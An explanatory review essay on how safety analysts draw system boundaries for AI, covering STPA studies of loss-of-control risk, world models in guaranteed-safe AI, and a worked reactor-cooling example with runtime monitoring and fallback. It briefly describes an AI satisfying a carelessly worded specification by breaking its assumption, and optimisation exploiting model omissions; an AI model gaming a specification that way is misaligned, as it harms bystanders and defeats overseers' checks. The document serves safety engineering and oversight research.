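Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, modelled a generic AI developer that uses its own AI agents to write code. They based the model on laws and on documents that real developers have published, and drew the boundary at the edge of the developer's organisation.

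Their six losses are all losses to the company: intellectual property, reputation, revenue, legal standing, adherence to its own ethical standards or safety policies, and its people's control over its infrastructure or code. The eight hazards are states of the company's operations. In one, the safeguards do not match what the model can do or how independently it works. In another, other systems have come to depend on the AI in ways that prevent a safe shutdown.

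Carlucci and colleagues put harm to society at a higher level. The theft of a company's secrets is a loss to the company, but for society it may mean that a dangerous technology spreads without control. They argue that mixing the two levels would "blur the system boundary" and make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on. They therefore leave deaths, and the loss of human control over critical infrastructure or the planet, to an analysis with society as the stakeholder.

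Drawing the boundary around the company does give the analysts usable requirements. One requires the company to match its safeguards to the model's abilities and, if it finds a gap, to strengthen them or restrict the model. The analysts could also check whether the public documents name someone responsible for each task. Four tasks had no named owner, including the catastrophic risk assessment that California law requires. The company may well have assigned them internally, but an outsider cannot tell.

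These analyses do not cover what happens after a problem gets out of the company. They do not model customers, rival developers or emergency services, so they cannot show whether any of them could limit the damage.

Their argument is stronger for the boundary than for the list of losses. They could have kept the company as the system and still added "people outside the company are killed or injured", just as the reactor's losses include deaths in the town. That loss is missing because they count only the developers and executives as stakeholders. The analysis would still include many hazards to the public, since a death would probably damage the company's reputation or legal standing, but a hazard that hurt only outsiders could not be linked to any loss.

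The same boundary also produced diagrams of very different sizes. For STPA, the analysts used three controllers: a safety and security team, the software engineers and the coding agent. They listed fifteen, including an executive responsible for safety, when they reviewed the published documents with a related method for early designs. A third method treated company policies as fixed during one coding task, although one of its findings concerns how those policies shift over weeks and months.

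Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts using the same sources "would plausibly produce different control structures and different hazard sets". They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to let others check the analysts' judgements rather than remove the need for judgement. The low agreement among accident analysts suggests that Carlucci and colleagues are right to expect differences.

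They set aside fault trees and FMEA, partly because those methods trace accidents to failed parts. That description is a little unfair to fault tree analysts, who also include components that work properly but at the wrong time.

They left outside the boundary the language model that helped them write about 250 loss scenarios and the separate instance that grouped these into about 30 types. They warn that using language models this way could skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of this kind of tool. With the tool inside the boundary, the hazards include a report being emailed with unresolved errors. Someone studying only the aircraft or infusion pump covered by the report would not list that hazard.

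### The layers above the operator

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, sketch a much taller control structure. At the bottom, people directly control a process that contains an AI. The organisation's managers may sit above them, followed by its executives, then regulators and the legal system. Neighbouring systems that contain AI can also affect each other, and the AI may have different controllers during design, development and operation. Fillingham also worked on this study.

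Barrett and colleagues first draw a larger structure, then analyse only a small part of it in detail, in which human controllers supervise a process containing an AI during operation. They say that they leave out the higher layers, the neighbouring systems and the earlier phases, and readers can see these omissions by comparing the analysis with the larger structure.

Regulators still enter the analysis through the first loss scenario for the human controller, in which nobody higher up has set adequate safety constraints, perhaps because AI has developed faster than the rules. An analyst can record this as a cause without giving the regulator a box in the diagram, but would need one to work out why the regulator failed to act.

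Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read the chats of terrorism suspects and flag planned bombings. It has one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and one hazard, an unidentified bomb threat. They want false alarms kept within limits, but they list no separate loss for innocent people whose messages the agency reads or whom the agent wrongly flags. Privacy comes up mainly as something the AI might value so much that it fails to report a threat. A civil liberties group could have used the same boundary and listed more losses.

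Barrett and colleagues also ask whether the method could help with an AI that nobody could control. Under STPA's usual rule, such an AI would seem to belong outside the boundary, like the weather. They argue that trying to draw the control structure could still help designers realise that they should not build the AI. That seems a good use of the method, though analysts must put the AI in the diagram before they know whether anyone can control it.

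### Citizens, courts and the public

In 2021, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* urged developers to include the organisations and institutions around an AI system. Kroll and colleagues go further and define an "AI system" to include people's incentives, cultural beliefs and "political-economic forces". Their definition is a useful reminder of what can cause harm, but it makes a poor boundary for STPA because it leaves almost nothing in the environment and no designer controls the whole system.

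*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a more workable way to include the public. The researchers studied Avola, software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. It applies written legal rules instead of learning from data. The researchers drew a first map, mostly from the city's public register of algorithms, and asked six people to add what was missing.

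Each group added the people and institutions it knew. City staff added the aldermen who commission the software, the city council, the interior ministry and both houses of parliament. Staff from civil society organisations added places to complain, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts. The ombudsman's staff, who help citizens in disputes with the city, added counsellors and youth support organisations. They added the least, and one of them called the map "a completely different way of thinking" from their work on the human side of a case.

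The researchers then did the STPA themselves and widened it in four steps:

1. **The caseworker** approves a wrong recommendation from Avola, and a citizen loses benefits.
2. **The complaints procedure** deals with each case separately, so nobody notices a repeated error or asks the developer to fix it.
3. **The ombudsman** cannot find out how the developers tested the legal rules, and so cannot answer a citizen's complaint properly.
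4. **Outside groups** consider going to court but lack the technical evidence to make a case.

The later steps concern a different loss, that a citizen cannot contest a decision. An analyst could have listed this loss at the start, but with a boundary around only the software and the caseworker, nothing in the diagram would have explained how it happens. The additions are also more useful than a general reference to political forces, because each is a specific body that can act. The aldermen, for example, can refuse to approve the software.

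The study is good evidence that the city's register left out things that matter for safety, but weaker evidence that outsiders improve an STPA, because no team of experts analysed Avola without them for comparison. De Troya and colleagues call the choice of what to document political, and ask who gets a say in it. In their own study, citizens appeared on the map, but the ombudsman's staff and civil society organisations spoke for them. No benefit applicants took part in the workshops, so it is unclear what they would have added.

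## How could engineers decide what an AI world model must include?

The researchers who studied the Dutch welfare software could add a court or an ombudsman to their diagram whenever they noticed one was missing. Engineers who want to prove an AI system safe can rely less on such later additions, because their proof covers only what is in the world model. If they leave something out, the system can still kill someone even if the proof is correct.

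### A guarantee relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that safety-critical AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which engineers would produce by building a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

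Without a world model, engineers can prove things only about the AI's outputs, for example that a cooling controller never requests more than 30 litres of water a second. To prove that the reactor won't overheat, they need a model of what the water does to the reactor. The result might have the form

P_M(the AI violates the specification) ≤ δ

where M is the world model and δ is a small number. This is the probability within M. The real probability could be higher if M is wrong.

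In their definition, Dalrymple and colleagues say that all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification "should be modelled", and overestimated where feasible. They add that the model need not be "complete", because the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where people use the AI. Both statements are sensible, but neither gives a procedure for finding the relevant effects.

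In their examples, the world model for a self-driving car includes the rest of the vehicle, other road users, the road layout, the time of day and the weather. The world model for an AI that manages a data centre includes the separation between tenants, the allocation of resources and the secure hardware, but not the electricity grid or the cooling water. These omissions fit the definition because the AI's specification covers only efficiency, legal compliance and security. A world model can therefore leave out the data centre's neighbours and still meet the requirement if the specification doesn't cover them.

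Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models on six levels of safety. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, Level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 is a model verified against the laws of physics. A higher level gives people more reason to trust what the model contains, but doesn't guarantee that the model contains more. For example, experts could audit every equation in a model of the reactor that omits the water main. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even perfect physics would not be enough, because safety also depends on starting and boundary conditions that nobody can deduce from physics. Level 5 uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. That would avoid the problem of deciding what to include, but no reactor controller could meet the requirement, because it can't cool the reactor in a world where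 the water main is dry.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions, and that a world model makes them explicit. This reply is good but incomplete. A model of the reactor's temperature and pressure doesn't include a statement that nobody else needs the water, so an auditor could easily miss that assumption.

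### What researchers have asked for since

ARIA, a British government research agency, funds work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) says the programme stopped investing in specialised AI systems because frontier AI had improved so quickly, and put more into general tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan as of May 2026, writes that as proofs get larger, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore developing tools to help people state their assumptions, find hidden ones and check them while a system runs. These tools could help someone notice a missing water main, but the plan has no rule for what a model must include.

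*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, Centre for Assuring Autonomy, York, 2026) distinguishes predicting the world from having justified confidence that a system will stay safe in it. To justify that confidence, Zou wants models that explicitly represent assumptions, uncertainty, causes and operating limits. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers also need to know how worsening visibility affects safety.

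*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti et al., 2026) comes closest to a method. It combines causes, probabilities and safety constraints in one formal model, which engineers can use to trace hazards and derive safety requirements, and it uses self-driving cars as an example. A causal model like this could show how heavy water use at one plant endangers another building, but only if somebody has included the pressure in the water main as a variable.

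In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a planner that finds no violations in its model can still be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event. Some models learn only what helps an AI earn its reward, which may not include the facts that separate a safe action from a dangerous one. Wang and colleagues call an error "decision-critical" if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plans are feasible or which one is safest. Engineers can test for this by comparing the decisions they get from two versions of the model.

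In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar test to possible futures. When a car turns left across traffic, the crossing will probably be clear, but a pedestrian could step out from a place the car cannot see. That future matters if including it changes which actions are acceptable, how they rank, or how much evidence the car needs before it acts. Ma and colleagues also warn that better calibrated probabilities cannot recover a hazard the model doesn't represent.

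Both tests would show that the water main matters, but only after somebody had put it in one version of the model. The same is true of most of the seven properties in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), such as the requirement that imagined futures obey physical and causal constraints. One of the seven is that the model should correctly identify which actions are safe. A model without the main would fail this requirement, but engineers would have to look outside the model to find out.

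### Six steps borrowed from engineers

Engineers already have ways to look for what a model leaves out. We combined practices from earlier sections into the procedure below. No source proposes it as a whole, and nobody has tested it.

1. **List the losses** in plain words, before anyone writes the formal specification.
2. **Derive the hazards** from those losses.
3. **List every interface that the AI's outputs cross.** Include the indirect ones, where something that the AI has changed goes on to affect something else.
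4. **Follow each effect outward** until it reaches a loss or the analysts have a stated reason to stop. Then work backward from each loss as a check.
5. **Choose the resolution.** Start with a coarse model and add detail where two paths depend on the same thing.
6. **Record what the model excludes**, the reason, and what would make somebody reconsider.

The first two steps come from STPA, and researchers have already used them on AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) starts from losses and allows language-model agents to be controllers. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to controllers that learn by trial and error but leaves this first stage unchanged. The third step resembles FMEA's interface matrix, and the fourth combines the forward reasoning of FMEA with the backward reasoning of fault trees. The fifth follows the advice in NASA's fault tree handbook to look deeper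 when two events may not be independent. The sixth extends the US Department of Defense's rule that an FMEA report must list what the analysts left out and why.

The most important part of the order is listing the losses before writing the specification. Engineers who write the specification first will tend to write it in terms of quantities they already know how to model, such as temperature. A list of losses gives them something to check both the specification and the world model against.

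### An AI that saves cooling water

Suppose the plant replaces its simple cooling controller with an AI that sets the flow of water to the reactor. The details here are illustrative. The old controller drew 10 litres a second throughout a ten-hour batch, or 360,000 litres. The AI's job is to use less water without letting the reactor overheat. It learns to draw 4 litres a second for nine hours, then 30 litres a second for the hour when the reactor nears its temperature limit. That comes to about 238,000 litres, a saving of about a third.

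The engineers build a world model with the reactor's temperature and pressure as its variables and the cooling flow as its input. Their specification requires both variables to stay below safe limits. The verifier proves that they will, and neither the model nor the proof contains a mistake.

Suppose the engineers follow the six steps. Someone asks why the original list of losses covers only deaths from the toxic chemical, and they change that loss to "people die or are injured, inside or outside the plant". The obvious hazard is still a release. Then they list the interfaces. The AI has only one output to the equipment, a number sent to the valve, but that number has several effects.

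| Interface | What crosses it | Where the effect leads | In the world model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI to cooling valve | The requested flow | The reactor's temperature and pressure, and possibly a release | Yes, in detail |
| Water main to plant | Up to 30 litres of water a second | Lower pressure for everyone on the main, including a care home with fire sprinklers | Yes, as one equation |
| AI to operator | The current flow, shown on a screen | An operator who mistakes a low flow for a fault may override the AI | Yes, as a range of things the operator might do |
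| Plant to sewer | Warm water | A treatment works that can handle it | No, because the water stays within the plant's permit. Reconsider if the permit changes |
| Plant to water company | Monthly water use | The company may connect new customers if the plant uses less | No, because new connections take more than a year. Reconsider every year |

The second row reveals a hazard the first analysis missed. The plant can draw so much water that the main cannot safely supply its other users. The engineers go back to the second step and add this hazard.

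They can now put a number on it. The pressure lost in a pipe rises roughly with the square of the flow, so a simple model for the pressure at the care home, in bar, is

p = 5 − 0.001 × (r + c + s)²

where r is the reactor's flow, c is the flow to other customers and s is the flow to the sprinklers, all in litres a second. Suppose the other customers use 20, the sprinklers use 10 during a fire, and the sprinklers need at least 2 bar to work.

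| Reactor's flow (litres a second) | Pressure at the care home during a fire (bar) |
|---|---|
| 4 (the AI's quiet hours) | 3.8 |
| 10 (the old controller) | 3.4 |
| 30 (the AI's busy hour) | 1.4 |

For nine hours out of ten, the AI makes the care home slightly safer than the old controller did. In the other hour, the sprinklers would fail. An analyst who looked only at the total amount of water would conclude that the AI had helped everyone on the water main.

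The engineers might not have found this by training a better model on the plant's records. The old controller always drew the same amount during a batch, so the records would contain little about what happens when the plant suddenly draws three times as much. More generally, Ma and colleagues note that data from past operation include outcomes only for the actions somebody took.

The water main also affects the engineers' first proof, which assumed that the reactor would get all the water the AI requested. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls for models that predict both how a machine changes its surroundings and how those surroundings affect it. If the care home's sprinklers come on during the AI's busy hour, the pressure at the plant will also fall, and an open valve may pass much less than 30 litres a second. A fire at the care home could therefore cause a toxic release.

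### Control and influence

The world model has to include the main because the designers' AI can lower the pressure in it by more than 2 bar. But STPA usually draws the system boundary around what the designers control, which on most readings leaves the main outside.

STPA can handle this, since "The plant draws too much water from the main" meets all three of Leveson and Thomas's criteria for a hazard. But, as with the European railway rules, control is a better guide to who has to act than to what engineers should study. To decide what goes into a world model, engineers need a second test, based on influence.

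One version of this test (again our own construction) compares two series of outputs the AI could produce in the same surroundings. Something outside the AI belongs in the world model if a loss would happen under one series but not the other, partly because that thing differs between them. The pressure in the main passes the test. During a fire at the care home, people could die if the AI draws 30 litres a second but not if it draws 10, because drawing more water lowers the pressure.

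Including only what the AI can influence isn't enough either, because that would leave out the wind, which the AI cannot change but which determines whether a release reaches the town. The two tests together give four cases.

| | The AI's outputs can change it | They cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **The designers control it** | Flow through the cooling valve: model it and limit it | Size of a reserve tank: put it in the model as a fixed number, and change the design if the proof fails |
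| **The designers do not control it** | Pressure in the main: model it, and limit what the AI draws | Wind, and demand from other customers: assume the worst within a stated range |

For the last case, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a technique that fits well with STPA's worst-case clause. When engineers cannot predict how people will behave, they specify a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier checks every one. Suppose the other customers might use anything up to 30 litres a second on a hot day. The reactor then has to stay below about 14.8 litres a second to leave the sprinklers 2 bar, compared with 24.8 if the others never use more than 20. The engineers need a maximum they can defend, but not an estimate of how often hot days occur.

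The limit could create a new danger, because an AI that can draw only 14 litres a second has less cooling available in an emergency. The verifier has to prove that the reactor stays cool while the plant stays within its limit. The AI might meet both requirements by starting to cool earlier. If no proof is possible, the plant may need a reserve tank or have to go back to the old controller.

Influence also depends on what the engineers compare the AI with. Ammann gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. This baseline is sensible for many AI systems because it excludes accidents that would have happened anyway. But a cooling controller that does nothing may let the reactor overheat, and almost any behaviour looks safe by comparison, so the old controller is a fairer baseline.

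### Where does influence stop?

The effects of the AI's decisions extend beyond the care home. Low pressure may lead the water company to run its pumps harder, which requires more electricity to be generated. The water savings may make the product cheaper, so the plant sells more of it and runs more batches. Analysts have to stop tracing effects somewhere, and several different rules for deciding where have good arguments behind them.

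Engineers could stop tracing an effect when it can no longer lead to a listed loss. This rule is the closest to Dalrymple and colleagues' requirement, and the only one that starts from what people care about. It also lets engineers ignore large but harmless effects, such as the warm water in the sewer. Its weakness is that they have to know roughly where a path goes before they can decide not to follow it.

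The tests from Ma and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues suggest that engineers can stop adding detail when more would not change any decision. This is the best rule for choosing the resolution, because engineers can check it by running the model with and without the extra detail. The limit on the reactor's flow depends on the other customers' total demand, so a separate model of each customer would add nothing. But the detail needed can change when the AI's options do. If the valve could pass only 10 litres a second, the main would not affect any decision, but it would matter again if somebody fitted a larger valve. Ma and colleagues add that engineers who remove a possible future from a model must say what happens to its probability.

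A simpler rule is to stop when an effect is small. Engineers routinely do this because no analysis would finish otherwise, and they can sometimes justify it with a pessimistic estimate of what they have left out. But small effects can add up. A main that can handle one plant's busy hour may not handle five plants that use the same AI and start their batches at the same time. Each plant's engineers could still correctly report that their own effect was too small to matter.

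Analysts could also stop where somebody else takes responsibility. The plant could promise to draw no more than 14 litres a second, and the water company could promise enough pressure for the sprinklers as long as the plant stays within that limit. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because each side proves its own guarantee by assuming the other's. People who understand the water main would then model it, and the plant's engineers would need only the limit. This seems the most practical way to end the path for the reactor, but the company has to agree, and each side has to check that the other is keeping its promise.

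The last possibility is to end the model at a point in time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a fixed period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The verifier then has less to prove, and the surroundings have less time to change. This approach can still miss slow effects. Ma and colleagues warn that a series of individually acceptable decisions can add up to an unsafe result. At the reactor, the water company might notice that the plant uses a third less water and connect a new housing estate to the main. Nothing would go wrong in the first year, but by the third year other customers' demand could exceed the assumed maximum.

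We would combine these rules, using the losses to decide which paths to follow, the decision tests to choose how much detail to include, and an agreed limit to end a path where someone else can take over. We would also set an expiry date for the whole model, and apply the rule about small effects only after asking how many copies of the AI there might be.

Engineers can also shorten the paths by restricting what the AI can do. A mechanical limiter on the cooling valve would cap the plant's influence on the main even if the AI went badly wrong. Restricting an AI whose output is text is much harder. A chatbot's answer crosses only one interface, to the person who reads it, but that person might do almost anything in response. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a formal rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. A model that allowed for everything a reader might do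 would not work, because some readers could turn even good advice into harm, so the verifier would never find a proof. Engineers could therefore complete the third step of the procedure easily for a chatbot, but might never finish the fourth.

### Checking exclusions while the AI runs

Each entry in the record of exclusions is a boundary assumption, and engineers can monitor some of these while the AI runs. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend looking for signs that the world model is inaccurate and disabling the AI if they appear. They add that some systems need a trustworthy backup, since nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car. The reactor also needs a backup, so a gauge on the main could trigger a switch from the AI to the old controller rather than close the valve.

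The engineers also have to decide what counts as a sign. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built from language models, proposes checking whether the agent is certified to act in the present situation. The check covers the physical surroundings, what the sensors can detect, the context, who has authorised the action, and social rules. The agent estimates the probability that it is outside its permitted conditions and uses it to set its safety margins, but the final answer is yes or no. For the reactor, the answer might be no whenever the pressure in the main falls below 3 bar.

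In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) suggests marking the parts of the model that are supported by too little data. In one example, a delivery robot that trained in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified.

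At the reactor, this would mean marking any flow above 10 litres a second as uncertified, because the plant has never drawn more than that. The AI could not have used its burst of 30 litres a second until somebody had tested it, even if nobody had thought of the care home. But the test would have to include a pressure gauge outside the plant, because engineers who measured only the reactor's temperature would find that the burst worked well and certify it.

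## What can a safety proof say about what its world model leaves out?

The engineers at the AI-run reactor found the care home because somebody listed everything that the cooling water affected. If nobody had, the proof that the AI keeps the reactor cool would not mention the water main but would still depend on it, because the world model assumes that the AI gets whatever flow it requests.

Engineers can deal with a gap like this in four ways. They can require the proof to hold whatever the main does. They can estimate the chance that the main fails and add it to the proved figure. They can run the AI only in conditions that match the model, and watch for signs that conditions have changed. Or they can agree in advance which events will make them redraw the boundary. The four differ mostly in how much the engineers have to know about the main beforehand.

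### Assume the worst at the boundary

STPA analysts assume the worst wind, and a verifier can likewise check everything the surroundings might do within stated limits, however unlikely. The model used for this lists the possibilities without giving them probabilities, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. A tossed coin needs a probabilistic model, but if an opponent can choose which side faces up, the model has to be nondeterministic.

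Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for human behaviour because they doubt that anyone could build a model of a person that is both accurate and understandable. Such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. A set of permitted behaviours is much simpler, and an auditor can dispute whether it is wide enough. Engineers could still use detailed models for the sensors and other equipment.

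For the reactor's incoming water, the engineers let the supply take any value above a stated minimum. The proof doesn't depend on why the supply drops, so it covers a burst pipe, a fire brigade drawing water and causes that nobody has thought of, as long as the supply stays above the minimum. For the plant's effect on its neighbours, the engineers replace a model of the main with a cap on the plant's draw, such as a limit of 14 litres a second agreed with the water company.

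But engineers must already know that the plant's draw can hurt people before they can choose the right cap. They can't tell from the reactor alone that it should be 14 litres a second rather than 30. Engineers who had never heard of the care home could still forbid the AI to draw more than the old controller did, which would protect any neighbours who were safe before. That would rule out the AI's bursts of cooling and perhaps much of the saving.

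The other difficulty is that wide limits may make a safety proof impossible. In the illustrative formula for the main's pressure, the reactor can draw up to 14.8 litres a second if other customers use at most 30. If they might use 40, the reactor's maximum falls to 4.8, less than half of what the old controller drew. If they might use 45, the care home's sprinklers could lose pressure in a fire even if the plant drew nothing, so no controller could meet the specification.

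Researchers who generate controllers automatically from specifications often run into this problem. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (2021) explains that in many cases no system can meet its specification against every possible environment, so designers add assumptions about what the environment will do. Brenguier's *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) warns that designers struggle to identify the assumptions they need and may choose stronger ones than necessary. It looks for the weakest assumptions that still allow a correct controller.

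The reactor's engineers could do the same by finding the lowest supply at which the verifier can still prove that the reactor stays cool. If that were 8 litres a second, they could ask the water company whether the supply ever falls below 8. That question is much easier to answer than "what could go wrong with the main?"

### State the assumption and charge for its failure

Engineers can instead leave the main out, write down what they assume about it, and add the chance that they are wrong. Let H be harm, and let A be the boundary assumption, here that the main keeps at least 2 bar of pressure throughout a batch. In each batch A is either true or false, so

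P(H) = P(H and A) + P(H and not A)

Harm with A false cannot be more likely than A being false in the first place. Therefore

P(H) ≤ P(H and A) + P(not A)

The verifier can put a limit on the first term, provided the rest of the model is right, but the engineers have to find the second. Suppose the verifier proves a limit of 10⁻⁶ per batch, and the chance that the pressure drops too low is 10⁻³ per batch. The sum is 0.001001, or about 1 in 1,000. At 100 batches a year, the proved limit alone would mean at most one accident every 10,000 years on average, but the engineers can only support a claim of at most one every ten years.

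A better proof would hardly help. If the verifier proved 10⁻⁹ instead, the sum would fall from 0.001001 to 0.001000001. (Vesely and colleagues gave the same warning about fault trees that ignore events outside the boundary.)

Safety engineers have used a similar bound for software. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert who believes a system's chance of failing when called on is below *y*, but sees a chance *x* that this is wrong. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the overall chance of failure is less than *x* + *y* − *xy*. For the reactor's numbers, this bound agrees with the sum above to within one part in a million.

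Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts to judge a safety system. The experts were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, but their answers implied an overall failure probability of about 1 in 100.

Assuming that harm always follows when an assumption fails is pessimistic. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) instead multiplies P(not A) by the chance of harm if A is false. In its example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) does a similar calculation for an assessor who is 99% sure of a claim of 10⁻⁹. If the probability is at most 10⁻³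 when the claim is wrong, the assessor can support a claim of only about 10⁻⁵.

If only one in ten low-pressure batches at the reactor led to harm, the probability of harm allowed for the assumption would fall to 10⁻⁴. But to establish that fraction, the engineers would have to study what happens when pressure in the main is low, which means putting part of what they left out back into the model.

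They also need evidence for P(not A). To be 95% confident that the pressure drops in fewer than 1 batch in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 batches without a drop, or 30 years of operation. The water company might already have suitable records.

What the number means also depends on what could be false. If the main occasionally runs low, each batch brings a new risk. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this kind of case. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a proved policy is safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 10⁻³ and 100 batches, that is about 90%. But if the engineers have made a permanent mistake about the main, it affects every batch, and one good year is some evidence that they haven't.

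This evidence builds up slowly. Bishop and colleagues consider a claim of 10⁻⁵ held with 80% confidence. An assessor would need 1,000 uses without an accident before believing even 10⁻⁴. At the reactor, that would take ten years. If the company retrained the AI during that time, some of the earlier evidence might no longer apply.

The main objection to adding the probability that an assumption is false to the proven risk is that engineers can do this only for assumptions they have thought of. They could use a much broader A, such as "nothing outside the model matters", and estimate its reliability from how often similar claims have failed. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are "so often wrong". Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1%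 and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinised as closely as the top ones. Neither gives a figure for world models, but even a 0.1% chance that A is false would be a thousand times larger than a proven risk of 10⁻⁶.

Ord and colleagues suggest reducing the doubt with a second, independent argument. If two independent arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million. The reactor's company could ask two teams to build separate world models, but both teams might omit the main for the same reason, so the company could not simply multiply the two models' chances of error.

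### An AI can make the assumption false

Leaving the water main out of a world model can make damage to the main more likely, whereas leaving a valve off a fault tree doesn't make the valve stick more often. The difference is that the AI uses its model to choose what to do. In a model without the main, the only drawback of a sudden burst of water is the water it uses. An AI trying to use less water overall will then use bursts if they help, even if they damage the main. Wang and colleagues describe the general problem that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

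The illustrative pressure formula shows how large the effect could be. Pressure falls below 2 bar when the total draw exceeds about 54.8 litres a second. With the old controller drawing 10, everyone else would have to draw more than 44.8 for that to happen. When the AI draws 30, they would only have to draw more than 24.8. Suppose everyone else exceeds 44.8 in one batch in 1,000, and exceeds 24.8 during the AI's busy hour in one batch in 20. The proof would still be correct, but engineers who took P(not A) from the plant's old records would use 1 in 1,000, when the probability with the AI would be 50 times higher, at 1 in 20.

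The bound therefore has to hold for everything that the AI is allowed to do. For the reactor, it becomes (this extension is our own)

P(H) ≤ 10⁻⁶ + the largest P(not A) that any permitted behaviour could cause

If the valve could pass 55 litres a second and nothing limited the AI, the AI could break the assumption in every batch by itself. The largest P(not A) would be 1, and the bound would guarantee nothing. A cap of 10 litres a second would bring the largest P(not A) back to 1 in 1,000. So engineers can't rely on an allowance for the assumption failing unless they also limit how much the AI can affect the main.

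A carelessly written specification makes the problem worse. Suppose the engineers require that "if the main keeps at least 2 bar, the reactor stays cool". An AI can meet this requirement by drawing enough water to bring the pressure below 2 bar, however hot the reactor gets. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a football coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player shortly before the end.

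Their technical example is a system that must answer every request at once. The designers assume that users will keep making requests but never repeat one before getting an answer. If the system never answers, users can't keep making requests without repeating one, so the assumption fails and the system satisfies its specification.

Bloem and colleagues think designers should also build a system to help its environment meet their assumptions where it can. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) shows how to generate controllers that do not prevent the environment from meeting them. This is a good rule for the reactor's AI, but the verifier could check it only with information about how the plant's draw affects the pressure, so the engineers would again need either a model of the main or an agreed cap.

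Things other than AI can also change the assumptions behind a safety claim. A controller that opens and closes a valve more often will wear it out sooner. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, so a good record from a million test miles might stop being a reliable guide. An AI differs in that it may search through thousands of possible actions, and the model's omissions can affect which one it chooses.

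### Find out where the model can be trusted

Engineers can restrict an AI to the conditions in which its world model works, much as a carmaker sets an operational design domain, but they first have to find out what those conditions are. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* argues that whoever deploys an AI trained, tested or guided in a learned environment should first validate that environment for its intended use. The AI should also behave safely when it meets something the environment omitted.

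Robotics researchers often validate a learned environment by checking whether robots score the same in it as in the real world. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) uses one model to generate video of what a robot would do and a second to judge how far the robot got with its task. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.989 with scores from real evaluations.

This is strong evidence that the environment can show which robot is better, but much weaker evidence about how safe any of them is, because a simulator whose failure rates were exactly half the true rate for every robot would still have a correlation of 1.

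The agreement also depends on which robot controllers the researchers test. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar controllers may be inaccurate for a controller that reaches new situations or exploits its errors. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore recommends testing a learned environment with controllers that optimise against it, to see whether they can exploit its errors.

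For the reactor, engineers could train several AIs in the model to save as much water as possible, then test the AIs' most unusual schedules at the real plant with a person ready to intervene. At least one of those schedules would probably include a burst of 30 litres a second, but the engineers would still need the gauge outside the plant to see the harm.

### Watch the assumptions during operation

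Once the AI is running, engineers can monitor the assumptions they know about. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what they should specify for each one. The table applies the list to the reactor, with illustrative details.

| What to specify | For the water main |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The pressure stays at or above 2 bar |
| Signal and how often it updates | A gauge near the care home, once a second |
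| Threshold | 3 bar |
| Response and deadline | Switch from the AI to the old controller within one minute |
| Who confirms or resolves the event | The shift supervisor, after calling the water company |

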